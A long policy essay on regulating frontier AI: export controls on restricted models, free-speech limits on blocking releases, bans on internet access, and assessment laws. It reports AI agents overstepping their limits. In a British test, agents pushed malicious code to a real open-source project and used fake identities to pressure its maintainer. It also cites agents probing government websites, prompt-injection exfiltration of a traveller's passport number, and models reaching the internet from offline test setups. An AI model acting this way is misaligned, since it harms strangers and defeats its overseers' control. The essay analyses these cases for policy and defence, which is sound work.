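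The government has a better chance of defending a restriction in court if it can present it as a matter of national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But in February 2026 the Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, even though the case concerned foreign trade.

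### When is using a model an export?

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it could rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for exports. The department had often sent "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, but no earlier letter had restricted so many people.

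According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter to Anthropic cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. It also cited the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. That section fits better, but it applies only if something is being exported.

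If a Canadian engineer without permanent residence works for Anthropic in San Francisco and can copy Fable 5's weights, giving her the weights is probably a deemed export to Canada, because she receives the technology. A Canadian student in Boston who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. This is a deemed export only if the company "released" technology or source code to him. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

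A similar problem arises when a programmer in Toronto uses the model, since the weights never cross the border. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology, and its supporters evidently thought existing law left a gap.

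The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In "distillation", a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. On this reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not turn every conversation into an export. A customer caught distilling the model would be a harder case.

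Another theory applies export controls to the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so working code for a cyberattack might qualify. This could justify controls on particular answers, but the June letter restricted whole models. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend such a broad ban as a precaution against unreliable safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how reliable the safeguards were.

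Even a valid export control does not stop a company from serving users it can identify as Americans. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not identify them in June but has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' nationality. A developer that can check nationality could keep its American customers under the next directive. Export law is therefore a poor basis for blocking a release altogether, even if courts accept that it covers remote use.

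### The lawsuit over the June directive

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because it could not recover what it lost to competitors.

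Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions. The case would not have been easy to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company generally has to show that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution.

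No judge decided any of these points. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No one appears to have challenged the directive since. No ruling therefore supports the government's reading of export law or forbids it to try again.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. Ordinary export-licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the Commerce Department could restrict a model with less consultation than it would need to license its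 export.

Courts sometimes question the government's claims about security. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's separate decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling does not settle what counts as an export, but it suggests that a judge would examine the evidence if a company could show that officials were punishing it.

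### India's permission rule of March 2024

India tried to require permission on even weaker legal ground. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory that any "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before Indian users could access it. The platforms also had to label possible errors in the model's output and report within fifteen days on what they had done. The advisory came about a week after a minister had accused Google's Gemini chatbot of breaking Indian law with an answer about the prime minister.

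The ministry based the advisory on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules from 2021. These require platforms to take care over what their users post, and a platform that doesn't can lose its protection from liability for that material. Neither the Act nor the rules set up a licence for AI models. The advisory did not explain how to apply for permission or who would decide, and it did not define "unreliable", although every language model makes some mistakes.

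Developers objected at once. On 4 March the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the requirement applied only to large platforms, not start-ups, though the advisory made no such distinction. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirements to obtain permission and submit a report.

The ministry withdrew the requirement after two weeks, without a court ruling. But until then, a platform that depended on the government's goodwill could not safely ignore it, whatever its lawyers thought. OpenAI was in a similar position in June 2026, when officials asked it to delay GPT-5.6.

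### Why US courts distrust bans before publication

A US statute that clearly authorised officials to block a model would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a ban before publication, because it keeps the public from ever judging the material. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

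The government has rarely met this test. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ban. Mark and Scher observe that the judge had direct evidence of what these bombs could do, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still largely predictions.

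Courts treat a licensing system somewhat differently from an order that bans a particular article. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. It did so because of the law's procedure, and did not rule out every system of advance review. Mark and Scher draw on this case and later ones to derive four safeguards for licences that affect speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

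### What the Bernstein case settled

The closest precedent for licensing AI models is a lawsuit over encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department classed the program as a weapon, so he needed an export licence to post it on the internet, where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995, and a federal district judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

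In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, that an application could wait indefinitely if it went to the president, and that an applicant had no real chance of review in court.

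EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, says such cases helped to establish that "code is speech", and it opposes export controls on language models for this reason. The outcome of his case supports that principle less than the slogan implies. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it was no longer a precedent. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules on encryption, and the appeals court sent the case back without rehearing it. Bernstein challenged the new rules in 2002, and the government said it would not enforce parts of them against him. The district judge dismissed the case in October 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat.

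The government changed its rules and avoided a final ruling. Mark and Scher write that it withdrew the case, which makes it sound as though it conceded more than it did. The Commerce Department likewise avoided a ruling in June 2026, when it lifted its directive before a judge could consider it.

Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and that opinion still stands. But the court also told judges to consider what the code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

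### Are a model's weights speech?

Mark and Scher apply this distinction to the parts of a model. Engineers discuss training algorithms, teach them at universities and write them in languages that people can read, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Weights mainly direct a machine's calculations, and nobody reads a trillion of them to learn the developer's opinions. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in Bernstein's case. This overstates the precedent, because the panel expressed no opinion on object code and later withdrew the whole decision.

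An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain. If so, the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test before restricting one. The blog post *The Once and Future Fable 5* accepts that code is technically speech but argues that governments already regulate many kinds of speech. The Lawfare essay also accepts that lawmakers may regulate AI systems if they pay closer attention to exactly what they are regulating.

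The dispute over weights may matter less than it seems, because blocking a model also blocks its output. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a model, much as it protects a letter typed on a computer. The First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that Americans had a right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though its foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate AI's output restrict speech based on its content and would be struck down.

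A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass "strict scrutiny", meaning it must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. A law with another aim, such as limiting noise, faces a less demanding standard. Some tests of a frontier model measure conduct, such as whether an agent can break into a computer network, while others depend on content, such as whether a chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen. Mark and Scher expect an approval regime to include both kinds, so its drafters should prepare for strict scrutiny.

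A law that lets the government block a release could survive a First Amendment challenge if it were narrow. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to bar an American group from training designated terrorist organisations, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that the same reasoning would support restrictions on a model that helps people make biological weapons, but they admit that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI too speculative. A licence that depended on a chatbot's political answers, as China's filing requirement does, would almost certainly be struck down.

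*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that an approval requirement could survive a court challenge. This is plausible for a short list of severe dangers and does not depend on the paper's doubtful claim about weights, but no court has tested it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the revised paper as a starting point.

### Writing a statute that would hold

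Congress would have to state plainly that an agency may block the release of a model, including to Americans, and say which dangers justify blocking it. One criterion might be that the model gives someone without specialist training substantially more help in making a weapon capable of mass killing than they could get elsewhere. "Unsafe" or "contrary to national security" would be too vague. The statute should also forbid officials from considering the political views in a model's answers.

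Technical tests would need to change more often than Congress could change them. Under the normal procedure for agency rules, however, the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a major draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. That would save up to eight months, but it would also remove criticism that might expose a bad test before a company had to sue over it. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying the dangers in the statute and letting the agency use a faster procedure only for the tests.

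The agency would also need a deadline for each decision, perhaps thirty days, with a rule that the developer may release the model if the agency misses it. A short extension might be reasonable if the developer had withheld information, but the statute should limit its length.

A developer whose product is already on sale can also claim a right to a fair procedure. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. The government can act before a hearing in an emergency, as when the Court let Chicago seize spoiled food in 1908. An authority could therefore shut down a dangerous model immediately if it gave the developer a hearing soon afterwards.

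The developer must also be able to reach a judge quickly, and the government should have to prove its case to that judge. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy is a weak reason to exclude them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might wait six weeks or more for full court review, and a model can lose much of its commercial value in that time. A right to a full hearing within a week or two would make an emergency order easier to defend.

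## Can a deployed model be kept off the internet?

A government that cannot or will not block a model's release could instead forbid anyone to connect the model to the internet. Such a ban is hard to write into law because a language model has no internet connection of its own that an official could order someone to cut.

### How a model reaches a web page

A language model takes in text and produces text. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for flights from Manchester to Lisbon. If the product has a search tool, the model writes a search request in a format its developer trained it to use. An ordinary program around the model recognises the request, sends the search words to a search engine and pastes the results into the model's input. The model then writes an answer or another request. If that program had no search function, the request would do nothing.

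Someone other than the developer may have written the program that connects a model to the internet. Many businesses rent a model through a programming interface, and their own software sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back. A travel agency could write a simple web search tool for the model in an afternoon and run it on its own computers. The developer would receive the text of any web page the agency's program sent, but could not easily tell whether it came from the live web or from a file.

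A ban has to specify who may not connect which AI systems to the internet. If it applied only to developers, ChatGPT would lose its web search, but a travel agency that had connected a model to the internet itself could continue. If it applied to every business that offers an AI product to the public, it would cover the agency but not a bank whose staff use the same tool internally. If it applied to everyone, it would cover a student who links a model to a weather site for a school project, and officials would almost never find out.

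The drafters would also have to define internet access. A model that can only read and answer a company's email doesn't visit websites, but it receives text from strangers and can send text back to them.

### One flight, with more and less access

A travel assistant with no internet connection can use only what the model learned in training and what the traveller types or pastes in. It can explain how connecting tickets work, but it may recommend an airline that has gone bankrupt since the model was trained. If the traveller pastes in a page of fares, the assistant still reads text from the internet, but only text that a person has chosen to show it. Some organisations accept this limit. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had set up a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet.

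The company could also download many web pages in advance and let the assistant search this stored copy. The assistant could look up last week's baggage rules, but not today's fares or free seats. Its searches would never leave the company's servers. A page in the copy could still contain hidden instructions to recommend a particular airline. Engineers call this prompt injection, and it can work on any model that reads material from strangers.

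An assistant that can open live pages can report today's fares. But opening a page also sends out its address, which can contain other data. A malicious page might get the assistant to open an address containing the traveller's passport number, which would give the number to whoever runs that site. Web software conventionally separates requests to fetch something from requests to change something, and a developer can permit only fetching. This helps prevent unwanted changes, but some badly built sites will cancel a booking when somebody opens a link.

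An allowlist limits which sites an assistant can contact, and a developer can combine it with any of the other limits. An assistant restricted to four airlines and one comparison site would find most flights to Lisbon but miss a cheaper airline that isn't on the list. It could not send the user's passport number to an unknown server. The protection is weaker if an approved site lets the public post reviews, because an outsider could hide instructions in a review and the assistant might be able to post the passport number there.

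To buy the ticket, the assistant has to fill in forms and pay. In the more cautious design, it stops before paying and shows the traveller the names, dates, price and refund terms. The surrounding program has to enforce this stop, because a model that has misread a page may also wrongly conclude that the traveller has agreed. But most travellers would soon click "yes" without reading if they had to approve every step of a long booking.

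The traveller could instead set a budget of £200 and let the assistant buy a ticket without asking again. The assistant could then book a cheap fare at three in the morning, but it could also buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. A faulty update could cause the same mistake for thousands of customers overnight.

A law against "internet access" would treat searching a stored copy of web pages the same as making a purchase without human supervision, although the purchase can do far more damage.

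### From ChatGPT to agents

ChatGPT could not open web pages when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and its knowledge of events largely stopped in 2021. OpenAI researchers had already described WebGPT in December 2021, a version of an earlier model that answered questions using a simple text-based web browser. WebGPT could send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links, but could not fill in forms. The researchers thought it was nowhere near capable enough to exploit even this access dangerously, but warned that the risk would grow as models improved.

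Microsoft put a chatbot with web search into Bing in February 2023. A month later OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. The first batch included flight searches from Expedia and Kayak. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could only fetch pages. The company said it left out transactions, such as submitting forms, because they raised more safety and security problems.

In July 2023 OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's browsing after finding that it sometimes displayed the full text of a page in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI restored browsing in September. So a developer can cut off a product's internet access for every customer at once if the product runs on the developer's own servers.

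Companies then let models act on websites. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a tool that let its Claude model operate a computer by examining the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could fill in a booking form but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. In a little over two years, the industry had gone from a chatbot without an internet connection to agents that could shop online. No American or European authority had to approve any of these steps.

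### Who has proposed a limit?

In an April 2023 essay for *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark listed "don't connect it to the internet" among old rules of thumb for powerful AI and complained that the industry had already broken them.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the same spring, is the most relevant survey of experts. It asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate fifty practices for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Of the 51 who replied, 50 agreed that these companies should set "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models after deployment, 42 of them strongly, and nobody disagreed.

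This result gives only limited support for a ban on internet access. The statement gave three examples of restrictions: who can use the model, how they can use it, and "whether the model can access the internet". An expert who wanted age checks but no limits on internet access could have agreed with it. The word "appropriate" also made the statement hard to reject, and it concerned what companies should do, not what the law should require.

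Another item in the survey proposed that companies contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by "air-gapping" them, which means running them on computers with no link to outside networks. Of the 51 experts, 41 agreed, 3 disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know. The item covered only dangerous models, and the experts answered before companies had begun to sell agents that could act on websites.

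Public opinion on keeping deployed models off the internet is mostly unknown. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 68% of respondents supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. People who support such a review may still want the model to have internet access, for example to look up train times.

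In Congress, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to giving the government power over AI systems' internet connections. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could order companies to disconnect potentially dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative. The department would use this power against particular systems, so most chatbots could presumably keep their search tools. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would also work through orders to individual companies.

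The power to disconnect is a small part of the Sanders and Casar bill, whose main purpose is to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until the new department had written safety rules, and that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as gaining support among Democrats, but thought it unclear whether the party's moderates would back it. Like the other bills before this Congress, it will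 lapse in January unless it passes first.

Proposals for international agreements have concentrated on the stage before deployment. For example, the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 mainly restricts large training runs and the chips they need.

No country or US state appears to have enacted a general ban on connecting AI models to the internet. The EU's AI Act takes account of a model's access to tools but does not forbid it. China's filing requirement does not forbid it either, and DeepSeek's chatbot can search the web.

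### The nearest existing practice

The closest thing to an official limit in the United States is voluntary and mainly concerns models still in training or testing. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an organisation that runs such agents should restrict the agents' network access to a strict allowlist and send all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.

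A gateway is a computer that stands between the agent's machine and the outside world. Suppose a tester wants an agent to install software from one particular server. The agent's machine has no direct route out, so its request goes to the gateway, which checks the address against a list of allowed addresses, records the request and passes it on. If the agent requests any other address, the gateway blocks the request and records it for the tester to read.

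A National Law Review article quotes the agencies' advice to design controls on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". After an incident, an organisation should confirm that its allowlist and shutdown mechanisms work before it restarts the agents, and could replay the incident to check whether the new controls would have caught it. The lawyer who wrote the article expects courts to use the practices as a benchmark for deciding whether a company acted reasonably. If she is right, a company that ignored them could be held liable in a lawsuit, even though no regulator would fine it.

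The practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, but the agencies wrote them mainly for developers and testers. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He says the agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes anything an agent does because of a prompt injection. If a hotel's web page tricked a booking agent into overpaying, the customer would lose money, but the agencies would not count it as a control incident. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in wider rules, but he reads the definition correctly.

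In May, CISA (2026) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published separate guidance for organisations that use agents. TechInformed reports that the agencies want a human to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. One of their examples is network egress, which means sending data out of the organisation's network. For the flight, a person would have to approve the payment and perhaps also the transfer of passport details.

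In September 2026, OpenAI announced a stricter limit on itself, a pause in training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference means running a model after training. Tools include much more than a web browser, so the pause was in one respect wider than an internet ban. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident in a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

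The pause suggests that OpenAI, a leading developer, considered some tools dangerous enough to stop using them for a time, even though this set back its research somewhat. It is weak evidence that a company would also pause a product its customers were paying for. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start the pause and what would be enough to end it.

Some governments regulate what automated programs do online, whether or not the programs use AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited using bots to deceive people about their artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A 2016 federal law forbids software that gets around limits on how many event tickets one buyer can have. These laws punish particular abuses of internet access rather than restricting access itself, so they place little burden on honest users but can be enforced only after someone has broken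 them.

Website owners can also use files to tell automated programs to keep out, but compliance is voluntary, so some owners go to court. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that could shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself, and Perplexity replied that a customer's assistant should be allowed to do what the customer may do. If courts side with website owners in such disputes, the owner of each large site could decide which agents to admit. This would resemble an allowlist, except that site owners would choose the agents, partly for commercial reasons.

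### What happened in 122 test runs

The most detailed evidence for limiting connections comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it gave agents hacking exercises on simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

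| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of actual harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

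Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that the testers had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out. Without that access, the agents could not have contacted the maintainer or anyone else outside the institute. The runs show that a capable agent with open internet access may use it against strangers without being told to.

Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), but this figure does not show how often a product on sale would do so, because the test conditions made it more likely. The filters were off, the exercises were hard, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts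 that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others.

The absence of incidents in the other five models' 44 runs also provides only limited reassurance. Even if the runs had been independent, a true incident rate of almost 7% would still be consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure combines all five models, and none of them had nearly enough runs to be cleared on its own.

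In its technical report, quoted by Willison, the institute calls it "uncertain" how far the agents could tell that their targets were real. This matters a great deal to researchers studying whether a model would knowingly deceive people, but it matters less for a rule about connections, because the maintainer received the same messages whether or not the model thought he was real.

The tests compared two sets of exercises, not two levels of internet access, so they don't show how much an allowlist would have helped. An allowlist would probably have blocked some of the actions, such as sending files to people through an online transfer service. But much of the worst activity took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a tester whose agents need to download tools would quite likely have put GitHub on the list. To prevent the fake identities as well, the gateway would have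 had to let agents download from GitHub but not open accounts or post there.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when they saw unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, rather than having it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

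All 122 runs took place in a laboratory, with versions of the models that nobody could buy, so a law that covered only deployed models would not have applied to them. Anyone who cites these runs to argue for a limit on internet access should therefore want the limit to cover testing and internal use as well.

### What a ban would cost and what it would miss

Ordinary users would lose the most from a ban on all internet access. A chatbot with a search tool can give current information and link to its source, so the user can check it. Without the tool, people would probably ask the same questions and get older answers with no links. A patient might not learn that a manufacturer had withdrawn a drug last month. Programmers would lose assistants that look up documentation and fetch the latest version of a library, and security teams would lose help with flaws published that morning. A stored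 copy of the web would restore some of this, but it would lack the newest information, which is often the most useful.

In the United States, a ban on models reading the web would also invite a First Amendment challenge, whereas limits on making purchases or breaking into other people's systems would be easier to defend.

Many of the harms that worry governments do not require a model to have internet access. A model can use what it learned in training to explain how to make a pathogen, or write a fraudulent email for a criminal to send. The method that Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable 5's safeguards did not depend on web access either. A ban on internet access would also not stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice or favouring one group of job applicants over another.

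Limiting a model's internet access would help most where an agent acts on its own, faster and on a larger scale than any person could, against people who never chose to use it. It would also make it harder for an outsider to steal a user's data through a malicious web page. Both dangers are serious, but they come mainly from the model's ability to send information and take actions online, and much less from its ability to search.

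Compliance would be easiest to check for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. An inspector could put a new page online with a random phrase on it, then ask the chatbot what the page contains. A correct answer would prove that the chatbot had access, but a wrong answer would not prove compliance, because the developer might have connected only some customers. If it had connected 1% of accounts, an inspector who tried 50 accounts at random would have about a 40% chance of finding a connected one. The inspector would do better to examine records of the traffic leaving the data centre, but would need legal powers to obtain those records and staff who can interpret them.

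Checking is much harder when a customer's own software connects the model to the internet. The developer could forbid this in its contract and look for signs of it, such as text that resembles a fresh web page, but it could easily mistake a saved document for a live page. It would also have to read more of its customers' material than many of them would accept. Agents that use an ordinary browser can be hard for a website to tell apart from people. A NIST report (2026) on monitoring deployed AI systems lists gaps and open questions even for organisations that want to monitor their own products. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anybody can connect a copy to the internet without asking.

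Technical limits can fail even when everyone intends to comply. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that models have already reached the internet from test environments meant to keep them offline. A law would therefore need to require monitoring as well as disconnection.

The case for a general ban is weak on this evidence, because a ban would remove the most useful and least dangerous kinds of access and would be almost impossible to check outside the large developers. The case is stronger for a narrower rule, which could cover frontier developers that run agents on their own servers, including in tests, and leave web search alone. Agents with strong hacking abilities could reach only the sites on an allowlist unless the developer could justify broader access. The software around an agent would have to wait for a person's consent before purchases,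 public posts and other actions that are hard to undo. Officials could inspect a handful of companies for compliance, though customers' own software would mostly go uninspected.

Even the narrower rule would need someone to decide which websites go on the allowlist. A developer that also sold flights or took commission from an airline would have a reason to leave competitors off, and a small airline might lose bookings without learning why. A law that required allowlists for products on sale would have to let website owners apply for a place and challenge a refusal.

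## What must developers keep assessing after release?

Giving a released model a web browser makes its earlier safety tests partly out of date, even though its weights have not changed. Further training and new kinds of users can do the same. Testing methods also become outdated. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works alone for hours.

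Even a check on launch day may come late, because a developer's staff often use a model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require the largest developers to keep assessing their models, and these laws cover some internal use.

### What the four laws require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The article sets no timetable. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

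Each signatory writes a general framework for managing risk. It also writes a Model Report on each model, which contains the test results and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It gives this report to the AI Office around the time of launch. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that the signatory must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains tools or uses more computing power per answer. A company's most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable successor will reach the market within a month.

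California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that exceed the computing and revenue thresholds New York uses for registration. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and review it every year. When they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

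New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly identical duties from 1 January 2027, in addition to registration. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Its registration and whistleblower rules also start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers do not need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

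| Law | What the developer assesses | How often | What forces a new assessment | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | Systemic risks throughout the model's life | At launch, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A material change, such as new tools | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | At each launch; internal use every three months | A "substantial" modification, which the developer defines | The public at launch; the state emergency office for internal use |
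| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | The public at launch; the financial services office for internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus compliance with the law | As in California, plus a yearly audit | As in California | The public at launch and, with redactions, after the audit; the state emergency agency for internal use |

### One model through 2028

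Suppose a company releases a large model on 1 February 2028, when all four laws apply in full. On launch day it publishes one document that can meet the requirements of all three states. It lists the model's intended uses and any restrictions, summarises the risk assessments and their results, and describes how far outside evaluators took part. The company can include all this in its "system card", the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. The AI Office gets the longer Model Report, and neither document needs anyone's approval.

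In May the company gives the model web access. Under the EU Code, new tools can require an updated Model Report. Because the company is making the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before European customers get the feature. In the American states, it needs a new report only if the change counts as a substantial modification under the company's own framework. If that framework counts only further training, the company could add a browser without publishing anything new.

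In August an agent running on the model breaks into another firm's servers. The damage comes to a few million dollars and nobody is hurt. Under the EU Code, the company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The state laws might not require a report when an agent breaks into a firm's servers, because an ordinary break-in falls outside their definitions of a "critical safety incident". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the term mainly by death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, with the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. Without such harm, an incident counts only if the agent deceived its developer to get around the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.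 California's definition is almost the same.

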